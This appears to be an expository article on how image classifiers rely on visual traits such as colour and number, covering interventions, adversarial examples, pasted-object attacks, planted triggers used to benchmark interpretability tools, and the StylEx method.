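# Visual traits, such as colour and number of parts, that change an image classifier's decision

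## How an image classifier decides, and what it means to change a visual trait

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Engineers train it by feeding labelled pictures to a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it returns the right labels, rather than by writing rules by hand. ImageNet, a standard dataset for training classifiers, has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A trained classifier can be very accurate even though the people who trained it may not know which features of a picture it uses to decide.

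A visual trait is a property of a picture that a person can see and name, such as yellow skin, a pointed ear, a striped coat or four wheels. Some of what a network learns matches such traits. Sometimes changing one trait is enough to change the label, which means the classifier relies on it. That reliance may be sensible or may come from an accident of the training pictures.

### From pixels to a class

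A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network is a stack of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that is adjusted during training, and adds them up. It then usually applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture.

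In a convolutional network, the weights of a unit form a small filter, perhaps five positions by five, and the network applies the same filter everywhere in the picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined one such network, InceptionV1, almost unit by unit. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves. Later layers combine these into detectors for larger things, such as a dog's head, from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car, from wheels and windows.

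*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version) and adds a code for the patch's position. It also adds one extra list, the class token, which doesn't represent any part of the picture. Each of the twelve or more layers then applies attention, in which each list takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and a step that processes each list on its own. The classifying layer receives only the final class token. In a convolutional network, neighbourhoods are built into every layer, but a vision transformer must learn nearly all spatial relations from examples, so it needs a lot of them. The paper's transformers were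 a few points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet alone, but competitive or better after training on 14 to 300 million pictures.

The last step is much the same in both designs. For each class the network computes a weighted sum of the final activations. This raw score is the class's logit. A formula called softmax then turns all the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

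pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The classifier chooses the class with the largest logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the formula for the probability of the first simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first class's logit minus the second's.

Many experiments use networks that were not initially trained to sort images into classes, and researchers turn them into classifiers by adding a small layer on top. CLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINO and its second version, DINOv2, learned from images alone. This difference in training affects what the models represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that responds to images of Brazil, including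 its flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. The closest candidate in DINOv2 responded most strongly to lamps.

### Traits and learned features

A learned feature is a quantity inside the trained network that rises and falls with something in the image. It may be the activation of one unit or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to influence the model's behaviour. The looser definition is more useful for classifiers, because researchers usually run experiments to learn whether a feature influences the output.

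Networks often do not have a separate unit for each trait, such as one for blue and one for wheels. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle likeness between them. Such a unit is called polysemantic. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports units that respond to things as different as lipstick and boar in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in the last layer before the classifying step. It also reports units that respond mostly to one thing, such as lines or the structure of coral. More recent models have polysemantic units too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows one in the last layer of DINOv2 that responds to several unrelated kinds of picture.

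Several features can also capture a single visual concept, as *VisionLogic* (2025) documents in both a ResNet and a vision transformer. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more things to represent than units, so it spreads each one over many units that also represent other things. Some features may not match anything people have a word for.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and co-authors thought that the typical unit or direction is understandable, but they acknowledged that many of their colleagues were deeply sceptical. Either way, calling a unit "the blue unit" is a hypothesis. Switching it off might remove something unrelated to blue, and might leave much of the classifier's information about blue in place.

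### Three places to change a decision

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of lemons from photographs of limes using a feature y that measures how yellow the fruit is, from 0 to 1. The logit for lemon minus the logit for lime is 6y − 3, so the decision boundary is at y = 0.5. A ripe lemon with y = 0.9 has a difference of 2.4, which the two-class formula converts to a probability of about 92% for lemon. At y = 0.4, the difference is −0.6, the probability of lemon falls to about 35%, and the predicted class changes to lime.

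Anyone who wants this lemon to come out as a lime can interfere at three places.

- **The image.** Repaint the fruit until y drops to 0.4. The product is a counterfactual image, a version of the picture in which one trait is different and as much else as possible is the same.
- **The activations.** Leave the photograph alone and overwrite y with 0.4 while the network runs. Raising or lowering an internal feature in this way is called steering. Finding the right feature is the hard part, and one tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands.
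- **The rule that leads from features to class.** Replace 6y − 3 with 6y − 6. The untouched lemon at y = 0.9 now gets −0.6 and the same 35%. Such edits make most sense in classifiers whose designers built them around a list of named traits.

All three routes end at the same number, but they are not equally good evidence. Repainting tests the whole classifier, but it can also disturb shading and texture, which makes it unclear which change caused the result. Overwriting y avoids this problem if y represents only yellowness, though it may put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. Changing the rule affects every picture, and since y never exceeds 1, the rule 6y − 6 can never favour lemon for any of them.

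The size of an effect also depends on how one measures it. Lowering y from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the probability of lemon from 92% to about 65%, but the predicted class stays the same, so this large drop adds nothing to the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes after an intervention. The change in probability also depends on where y starts. A step of 0.1 in y always moves the logit difference by 0.6, but it moves the probability by about 15 points if the step straddles the boundary and by less than 4 if y goes from 1.0 to 0.9. This is a good reason to measure in logits, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) does in its search for the traits that sway a classifier.

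### Why a correlation is not enough

The invented network has one more feature, t, which tracks how pointed the ends of the fruit are. In the training photographs, every lemon is yellow and pointed, and every lime is green and round, so t predicts the output about as well as y does. But t does not appear in the output formula, 6y − 3, so reshaping the ends of the fruit while holding its colour fixed would not change the output. Yellowness and pointedness are confounded here because they always occur together. Someone who saw only these photographs could not tell which trait affects the output, or even whether y measures yellowness or pointedness.

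Researchers often look for a trait inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the trait from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and ran them through untrained networks with random weights. A probe could read the colour perfectly, even though the networks had not learned anything. After training on one trait, the networks held less information about the others, but probes could still read them at better than chance.

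The gap can open in both directions within one model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and bars on an empty grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. They then took a picture with two objects and a copy with one object removed, and transplanted the activations of single patches from one run into the other. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, and transplanting those patches did nothing to the output. In the middle layers probes recovered the count only poorly. There, though, transplanting the patch of the object that appeared in *both* pictures moved the answer from 1 to 2. Probes alone would have pointed to the wrong layers. (The pictures are about as simple as pictures get, and the experiment used a single trained model, so the exact layers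 should not be taken as general.)

An intervention means changing one thing on purpose, in the image or inside the network, and observing how the output changes. Because the experimenter sets the value of the trait, an intervention can separate the effects of traits that usually occur together, which correlation cannot do. For example, if the experimenter removes the yellow from the skin and leaves the pointed ends as they were, the pointed ends cannot explain any change in the output. Reliance, the degree to which an output depends on a trait, should therefore be measured by intervention.

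Changing a trait is informative only if the intervention did what the experimenter thinks it did. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined the common practice of deleting the direction that a probe has found and checking whether performance drops. In every case tested, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the information at the original accuracy. The deletion had not removed the information, so an unchanged performance shows very little about whether the network uses it. A big drop is also ambiguous, since the deletion may have damaged something else. Jiang recommends deleting repeatedly until little is left to find, and comparing the damage with that from deleting random directions. With this correction, parts of the network that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the performance on the task. Similarly, the effect of changing a lemon's colour in a picture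 should be compared with the effect of an equally large change that leaves its colour alone.

### Trait edits and adversarial examples

It is much easier to change a classifier's decision without changing any visual trait. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a fast way to make one. The method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the correct answer less likely, then moves every value by the same tiny amount ε in that direction.

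They explain why the attack works using a model that takes a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average size m, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007, the size they used on ImageNet, and an average weight of 0.003 (an invented figure), the score moves by about 3.2. That would be enough to move the lemon's score from 2.4 to below zero, while the picture would look the same to a person.

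Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using a larger ε of 0.25. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, they could print the best possible attack as a picture, and it did not look like anything to do with 3s and 7s. A sentence such as "I made the fruit greener" can describe a trait edit, but no comparable sentence describes the attack on the digits.

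Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally hard to tell apart. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that the search for either is defined as finding the input closest to the original that gets a different class. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how strictly they must stay close to the original. For visual traits, the more useful test is whether a person can see and name what changed, and *Explaining in Style* rejects adversarial examples as explanations because they fail it.

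Some adversarial attacks probably carry traces of real traits, so the border between attacks and trait changes is not perfectly clean. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that attacks strong enough to work from many viewpoints begin to look like something. For example, a picture of a cat altered so that a classifier labels it a computer acquires computer-like parts. They also showed altered pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, and the alterations influenced what people reported seeing.

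The problem persists even with the main defence, which is to train on attacked pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a large convolutional network trained this way that classifies 78.8% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 60.1% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255. This complicates trait editing, because a program that can alter any pixel and is designed only to flip the class can add an adversarial pattern alongside the visible change. People will then mistakenly attribute the new classification to the visible change.

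### The predicted class and the object

Painting a lemon green changed the classifier's output, but the fruit is still a lemon, so the finding is about the classifier. *Explaining in Style* states that it aims to explain what classifiers learn, including their biases, rather than what makes the true label correct.

The true label of an edited picture can be unclear, because no camera took the picture and it may not show a real fruit. By convention, Elsayed and colleagues keep the label that people gave the original, assuming that a small alteration does not change the true class. That assumption is reasonable for tiny pixel changes, but trait edits can be large. If the retouched lemon is green all over and round at the ends, most people would also call it a lime, so a classifier that changes its answer from lemon to lime has not made a mistake.

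## Pasted objects and coloured marks that change the class

Early attempts to change a classifier's decision through something a person could name were manual. Researchers studied pictures of what a network had learned, guessed which everyday object would change the predicted class, and tested the guess by pasting a photograph of that object into an image. They made the pictures with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until a chosen unit, or combination of units, responds strongly.

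### A map of learned features

Units rarely work alone, so a picture of one unit can be hard to interpret. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead drew the combinations of activations that real photographs produce in InceptionV1. They built each atlas in four steps.

1. Run one million ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, record the activations at one random position in the chosen layer, which gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
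2. Use a program called UMAP to place the million lists on a flat map, so that similar lists tend to land close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map, average the lists in each cell, and use feature visualisation to draw an image that would produce roughly that average.
4. Estimate which class each cell supports, and label the cell with it.

The estimate in the last step is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the rate at which a class's logit rises with it. In an invented example, an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 if raising it by 1 would add 0.3 to the "baseball" logit. This calculation is straightforward in the last layer before the logits, but only an approximation in earlier layers.

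In the atlas of a middle layer, round food and fruit lie together, arranged mostly by colour, in cells that support "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Carter and co-authors also traced a path through the fruit along which the number and size of the fruits seemed to change. This is only a hint that the network represents number, because size changes along the same path, and because they drew the path afterwards on a flattened map without knowing how it runs through the full space of activations.

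To look for weaknesses, they sorted activations by how much more each supported one of two similar classes than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and its activation supported "baseball" more than any other class. They attributed this to a single detector that responds to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

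Two other comparisons worked in a similar way. A round, shiny, metallic feature that supported "steam locomotive" also helped the classifier distinguish scuba divers from snorkellers, probably because it responded to air tanks. Pasting noodles into an image of a frying pan pushed the classifier towards "wok", but less effectively.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training images. The patches produced the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they counted an image as a success if the patch worked in any of the four corners at any of the sizes they tried. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise, to check that the patches did not change the class just by covering up the whale. They tested only one network and did not find a patch of this kind for every pair of classes.

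### Searching through an image generator

With an atlas, someone has to notice an odd picture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, let an optimiser look for the weakness and left only the interpretation to a person. An ordinary adversarial patch, optimised pixel by pixel, usually comes out as a fine pattern that nobody can describe. They therefore searched through BigGAN, an image generator that had learned to produce realistic pictures from photographs. (Other researchers train a generator on the classifier itself.)

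The search adjusts a change δ to the generator's internal activations. At each step, the generator draws a patch, and the program distorts it at random, for example by blurring or rotating it, and pastes it at a random position into a random photograph of the source class. The classifier then processes the result. In simplified form, the search looks for the δ that minimises the average of

−log p(target class) + λ × TV(patch)

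The first term is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. The second term discourages fine noise by penalising total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The weight of this penalty is λ. The same patch has to work in many photographs and positions, so it cannot depend on the details of one image.

These patches covered a sixteenth of the image. Casper and co-authors pasted in pieces cut from the centre of real target-class photographs as a baseline for patches aimed at random target classes. Those pieces gave the target class an average probability of only about 0.2%, so the patches found by the search were much more effective than a small picture of the target.

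### The bee and the traffic light

Researchers searched for patches that would make ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The resulting patches showed coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the circles mattered, so they looked for a real object that had them and pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The classifier had given "bee" a probability of 55% before the traffic light was added, and it gave "fly" 97% afterwards.

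The paste had a large effect on the classifier's output, though a small one might have been enough to change the class because the classifier was already unsure about this bee. "Fly" had at most 45% before the paste, and "bee" had at most 3% after it, so the difference between their logits moved by at least about 3.7. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for this attack and showed the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which the probability of "fly" rose most. They don't report how often the class changed across all 50, so it is hard to say how often the attack works, and they describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

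It is also unclear which trait changed the class. A traffic light has round red, amber and green lamps, usually three in a row, in a dark casing. The synthetic patches could have worked through a hidden adversarial pattern, but an ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same one. Still, pasting in the photograph changed colour, roundness and number together, so the experiment supports only the claim that something about a traffic light changes the class. Coloured circles are a reasonable guess.

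Whatever the trait is, it may matter only when there is a bee in the picture. When the researchers optimised pictures for the class "fly" alone, they found little that resembled a traffic light. Similarly, in a second colour case, a blue object could change the classifier's decision from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant", although pictures optimised for "African elephant" were no bluer than those optimised for "Indian elephant".

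A better test would replace the traffic light with simple drawn panels, pasted at the same positions in all 50 bee photographs. Each panel could have one to four marks, either coloured or a grey of matching brightness, and either circles or squares of equal area. That makes 16 panels and 800 images. For each image, the experimenter would record the "fly" logit minus the "bee" logit and subtract the value for a blank panel.

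If coloured squares worked as well as coloured circles and grey circles did nothing, the cause would be colour. If only coloured circles worked, it would be a mixture, which can be measured as

(coloured circles − grey circles) − (coloured squares − grey squares)

A result near zero would mean that the effect of colour does not depend on the shape. Testing the effect of number requires one more control, because adding circles also adds coloured area. In a second series, the circles would shrink as their number grew, keeping the total area fixed. If three small circles were then no more effective than one large one, the number of circles would probably not be the cause. The 2021 paper reports no test of this kind.

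### How common such weaknesses are

A few striking examples could have been picked from many unreported attempts. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) therefore automates the choice of object as well. Its program makes ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes, a source and a target, and searches 265,457 natural images for those whose activations near the end of the network are most similar to the patches' activations. It discards any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely classes, pastes 300 of the rest onto photographs of the source class, and keeps the best ten.

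The program found working patches for all nine ImageNet cases known at the time, including three from the activation atlas and three from the 2021 paper. Some of its new discoveries also seem to involve colour. For instance, red and orange cars pushed images towards "fiddler crab", and black-and-white birds towards "killer whale".

They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches it selected, only 6.9% worked at least half the time, but that is still about 3,450 patches of natural objects that reliably change the class. For pieces cut from real photographs of the target class and screened just as strictly, the figure was 10.4%. When the source was an item of clothing and the target something from traffic, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often. Bees and flies, or whales and sharks, are easier cases because the classes are already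 close.

Automated methods can find patches that change a classifier's decision without identifying the trait responsible. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of patches that made a classifier label redbones as vizslas, another breed of dog. Several of the patches had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass in common, and looking at the patches was not enough to tell which of these mattered.

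### Misleading and manipulated pictures

All of this work starts from synthetic pictures, and there are good reasons to distrust them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such pictures help people predict what activates a part of InceptionV1. Participants saw examples of what strongly activates that part, then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it. With synthetic pictures as examples they were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs, which are a simpler method, they were right 92% of the time, and they were also faster and more confident.

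A more serious objection is that the visualisations may not reflect how the network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they manipulated the visualisations of every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

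They also checked InceptionV1, a network that nobody had tampered with. If a picture drawn for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for such pictures were about as similar to those for photographs of unrelated classes as to those for photographs of the same class. The similarity to photographs of the same class rose only in the last third.

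Feature visualisation searches for the input that activates a unit most. This is part of the trouble, because many different functions have the same peak. Geirhos and co-authors proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them cannot guarantee a better prediction of its activation for a new image than the midpoint between those two values. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so the visualisations can still be useful in practice.

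Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods, including real images. The pasting experiments largely fit that advice, because researchers only get the idea of a baseball or a traffic light from the picture and then test it on a photograph. A misleading picture usually just leads to a wasted attempt, but it can also hide a weakness, because nobody will paste in an object that no picture suggested.

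Someone can deliberately hide what a feature responds to, even without adding a circuit to the network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) retrained existing networks, including vision transformers, so that a feature's visualization showed a picture the researchers had chosen. It found that the photographs that activate the feature most strongly still reveal what it responds to.

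Newer methods produce clearer pictures. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) found that people understood its visualisations better than those of MACO, an earlier method. This is progress on the problem Borowski and co-authors measured, but it does not by itself show that a network processes the new pictures as it processes photographs.

### Tests with planted triggers

Nobody knows the right answer in the bee-and-fly case, so it is hard to tell whether a tool led people to it. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 paper by planting weaknesses themselves. They retrained a ResNet-50 on slightly altered data so that 12 triggers would each produce a particular wrong class. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that produced "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar spots or wood grain. The other four were objects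 that occur naturally in photographs. For one of these, the researchers relabelled training images that contained a fork as "cicada".

They then tested nine tools. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were often similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, which made it harder to choose correctly from a vague resemblance. Feature-level patches and the automated search for natural objects were among the best tools, but no single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time overall. Pictures from several tools together worked better than those from any one tool.

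These scores could overstate or understate how useful the tools are. Planted triggers have an unusually strong effect on the class, so they may be easier to find than natural weaknesses. But a tool that fails on 12 artificial triggers might still be useful elsewhere.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition to beat the best earlier score of 49%. A modified version of the feature-level patch method set a new record. The network also contained four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and both the record-setting method and another entry, TextCAVs, identified all of them. TextCAVs uses words in place of pictures and ranks concepts by how strongly they affect a class.

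Both successful methods compared the tampered network with a clean one, which makes a planted trigger easier to spot. Someone investigating why a traffic light makes a classifier label a bee as a fly has no clean copy to compare with. The tools also still had trouble with style triggers, which spread a texture or pattern over the whole image and were harder to find than an object in one place.

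## Finding traits with an image generator trained on the classifier

A generator trained only on photographs may never draw the small detail that a particular classifier depends on. *Explaining in Style*, by a group at Google, addresses this by using the classifier's output while training the generator. Its system, StylEx, reconstructs a photograph, changes one property at a time, and measures how each change affects the classifier's output. People don't have to guess beforehand which properties matter, and only need to name the changes afterwards.

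### Training the generator

The researchers started from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real photographs. A long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls what StyleGAN2 generates, and earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable property.

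An ordinary GAN starts from random numbers, so it cannot redraw a given photograph. StylEx adds an encoder, a network that turns a photograph x into a list of 512 numbers, w. It then appends the classifier's output for the photograph, C(x), to that list, a step called conditioning. Linear formulas turn the combined list into the style coordinates, which therefore depend directly on the classifier's output. The generator uses these coordinates to draw a rebuilt picture, x′.

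Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** This is high when the discriminator can tell that x′ is not a real photograph.
- **Path regularisation.** This comes with StyleGAN2 and keeps the generator smooth, so that steps of equal size in its input change the picture by similar amounts.
- **Reconstruction loss.** This compares x′ with x in three ways: pixel by pixel, by a measure of perceived similarity, and by running x′ back through the encoder to see whether it gives the same w.
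- **Classifier loss.** This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output on the rebuilt picture and its output on the original.

With two classes, where the classifier gives "dog" a probability p for the original and p′ for the rebuilt picture, the classifier loss is

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.9. The loss is about 0.01 if the rebuilt picture gets 0.85, and about 0.31 if it gets 0.6. A tiny lesion on a retina covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction loss, but it can greatly raise the loss on the classifier's output, because that output changes when the lesion disappears.

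### The search for traits

A trained generator has many style coordinates, and most of them have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. A search procedure called AttFind picks out the ones that do. To find what pushes pictures towards a class y, such as "dog", it goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures that the classifier does not label y.
2. For each picture, raise and then lower each style coordinate by a fixed amount, redraw the picture, and record the change in the logit for y.
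3. Average these changes over the pictures, separately for raising and lowering.
4. Discard any coordinate that increases the average logit in both directions.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
6. Remove the pictures in which that change alone raised the logit by more than a threshold, since it already explains them.
7. Repeat with the remaining pictures and coordinates until no pictures are left or the list of traits is long enough.

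The following invented round has four pictures of cats, four coordinates and a threshold of 1.5. Each entry is a change in the "dog" logit.

| Coordinate raised | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Mean | Mean when lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

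C has the highest mean, but lowering it also makes the pictures more dog-like to the classifier, so it probably just disturbs them. The search discards C and selects A. A pushes cats 1 and 2 past the threshold, so they drop out. D has the next highest mean over all four cats, but it works on the same two cats as A. For cats 3 and 4, which A did not push past the threshold, the mean is 1.1 for B and 0.1 for D, so the second round selects B.

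The resulting list of traits describes a class in general. For a single picture, StylEx can rank the traits by their separate effects on that picture, or combine them one by one, adding the most effective remaining trait each time, until the classifier's decision changes. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classifier's decision between "sick" and "healthy".

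### What turned up

The researchers ran StylEx on classifiers built on MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. Each classifier was at least 95% accurate on its test pictures. The researchers took the traits in the order the search produced them, without picking out the ones that looked good. They also named the traits.

The top four traits in *Explaining in Style* for cats and dogs were an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, eye size and eye shape, including the slit of a cat's pupil. For perceived age, they included skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and white hair. The leaf classifier relied on the leaf's base colour, a rotten tip, spots and blight. For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, the search found fatty deposits called exudates, pale "cotton wool" patches and bleeding, all known signs of retinal disease.

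The hardest test was a classifier for the 200 bird species of CUB, a dataset labelled with traits such as wing colour and bill shape. For Brewer's blackbird, the top traits were a black belly, black upperparts and a solid wing pattern. For the yellow-bellied flycatcher, they were a grey head, a grey belly and breast, and yellow upperparts. A grey belly is slightly odd for a yellow-bellied bird, but the trait labels don't show whether more grey raises or lowers the score.

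Most of these lists include colour, but none includes number of parts. This is only weak evidence that number doesn't affect a classifier's decision, because the classes don't differ in their number of parts. Cats and dogs, for example, have the same number of ears.

### Whether people recognise the traits

A trait is useful as an explanation only if people can see what it is. In the first part of the user study, participants watched two animations of one trait and then chose which of two new animations showed the same trait, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier method that takes a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier and selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

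With StylEx's top six traits, participants were right 93% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for the earlier method. The scores were 98% against 85% for perceived age, 96% against 78% for perceived gender, and 92% against 91% for leaves.

In the second part, other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone who saw the glasses trait wrote "glasses". For all but one of StylEx's traits, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the earlier method's traits.

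Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both parts with 30 people each and got similar scores (94% for gender and 98% for age). Participants had more trouble with skin colour than with most traits. Their most common word for it was "bright", which only 37% used, followed by "skin" and "light". Those words describe different things, so this coordinate may change the lighting along with the skin.

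Participants were asked to name only the most prominent change, so a coordinate could also alter something else and still get a perfect score.

### How often a few traits are enough

Next, the researchers changed up to ten traits in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how often the predicted class changed. They repeated this with the earlier selection method and with a version of StylEx whose generator had no conditioning and no classifier loss.

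| Classifier | Earlier selection method | StylEx, generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns of figures use the same kind of generator but differ in how they choose coordinates. The earlier method selects coordinates that *correlate* with the class, while AttFind changes each coordinate and measures the effect. This difference alone raises the flip rate for perceived age from 16.9% to 93.0%. For leaves, people recognised the earlier method's traits 91% of the time, but changing those traits flipped only 14.6% of the images. A trait can therefore be visible and typical of a class but have little effect on the classifier.

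Training the generator with the classifier makes almost no difference for faces but helps a great deal with other images. Without this joint training, the classifier classified every retina the generator drew as healthy, so there was no disease to add or remove. *Explaining in Style* attributes the gains for retinas and leaves to the small, local signs that separate the classes. The figure for wild cats also rose, from 18.9% to 66.7%, but this explanation less obviously applies to them.

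The figures in the last column vary because some pairs of classes differ in more ways than others. A diseased retina differs from a healthy one in a few kinds of mark, so redrawing those marks removes most of the difference between the classes. A cat differs from a dog almost everywhere, so changing ten traits leaves most of the differences in place. The researchers had to change 40 traits to flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the cat and dog images.

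Suppose a picture has a logit of 8 in favour of "cat", and changing each trait lowers it by 0.25. If the effects add up, which they may not, changing ten traits lowers the logit to 5.5, and it takes 33 to change the classifier's decision.

Changing a few traits is enough to flip the classifier's decision when the classes differ in few ways, or when the classifier uses only a few of their differences. The flip rate doesn't show which is the case. Whether a few traits are enough also depends on how close the pictures already are to the classifier's decision boundary. Old and young faces differ in many ways, but changing ten traits flips the decision for nearly all of them, possibly because age is gradual and so more faces lie near the boundary.

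An explanation with 40 parts is hard to use, and the 40 coordinates may not be 40 different traits. When van de Geijn and colleagues ranked the traits for one face, they listed "white hair" and "shiny white hair" separately. The cat and dog list also has two entries for the eye. The user study covered only the top six traits, so it is unknown how many of the 40 a person could name.

### What the edits can and cannot reveal

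The search will miss any trait that none of the generator's coordinates controls, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. The generator could also learn to reduce the classifier loss by adding an adversarial pattern instead of drawing the detail, so a visible change in the image could come with a hidden pattern that affects the classifier's decision.

Bundled traits are harder to deal with because some traits occur together in real life. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) separates two questions about a face classifier: what happens if only the hair turns grey, and what happens if the person is old, with hair and glasses free to change as they would with age. The classifier labelled every aged version of two example faces "old", but it still labelled another aged face "young". Changing a coordinate that mixes grey hair with wrinkles doesn't cleanly test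 either question.

Lang and Mosseri (2022) write in *Introducing StylEx* that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks with photographs of the eye and retina and chest X-rays. StylEx found signs that doctors already knew, such as the spokes of a cataract and an enlarged heart. The distinction between classifier and reality matters for another of its findings, that thicker eyeliner made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin.

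Eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin, but low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same eyeliner trait raised the classifier's prediction that the person was female. The expert panel that reviewed the traits concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder. The X-ray classifier responded to image exposure, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and images from those machines vary more in quality.

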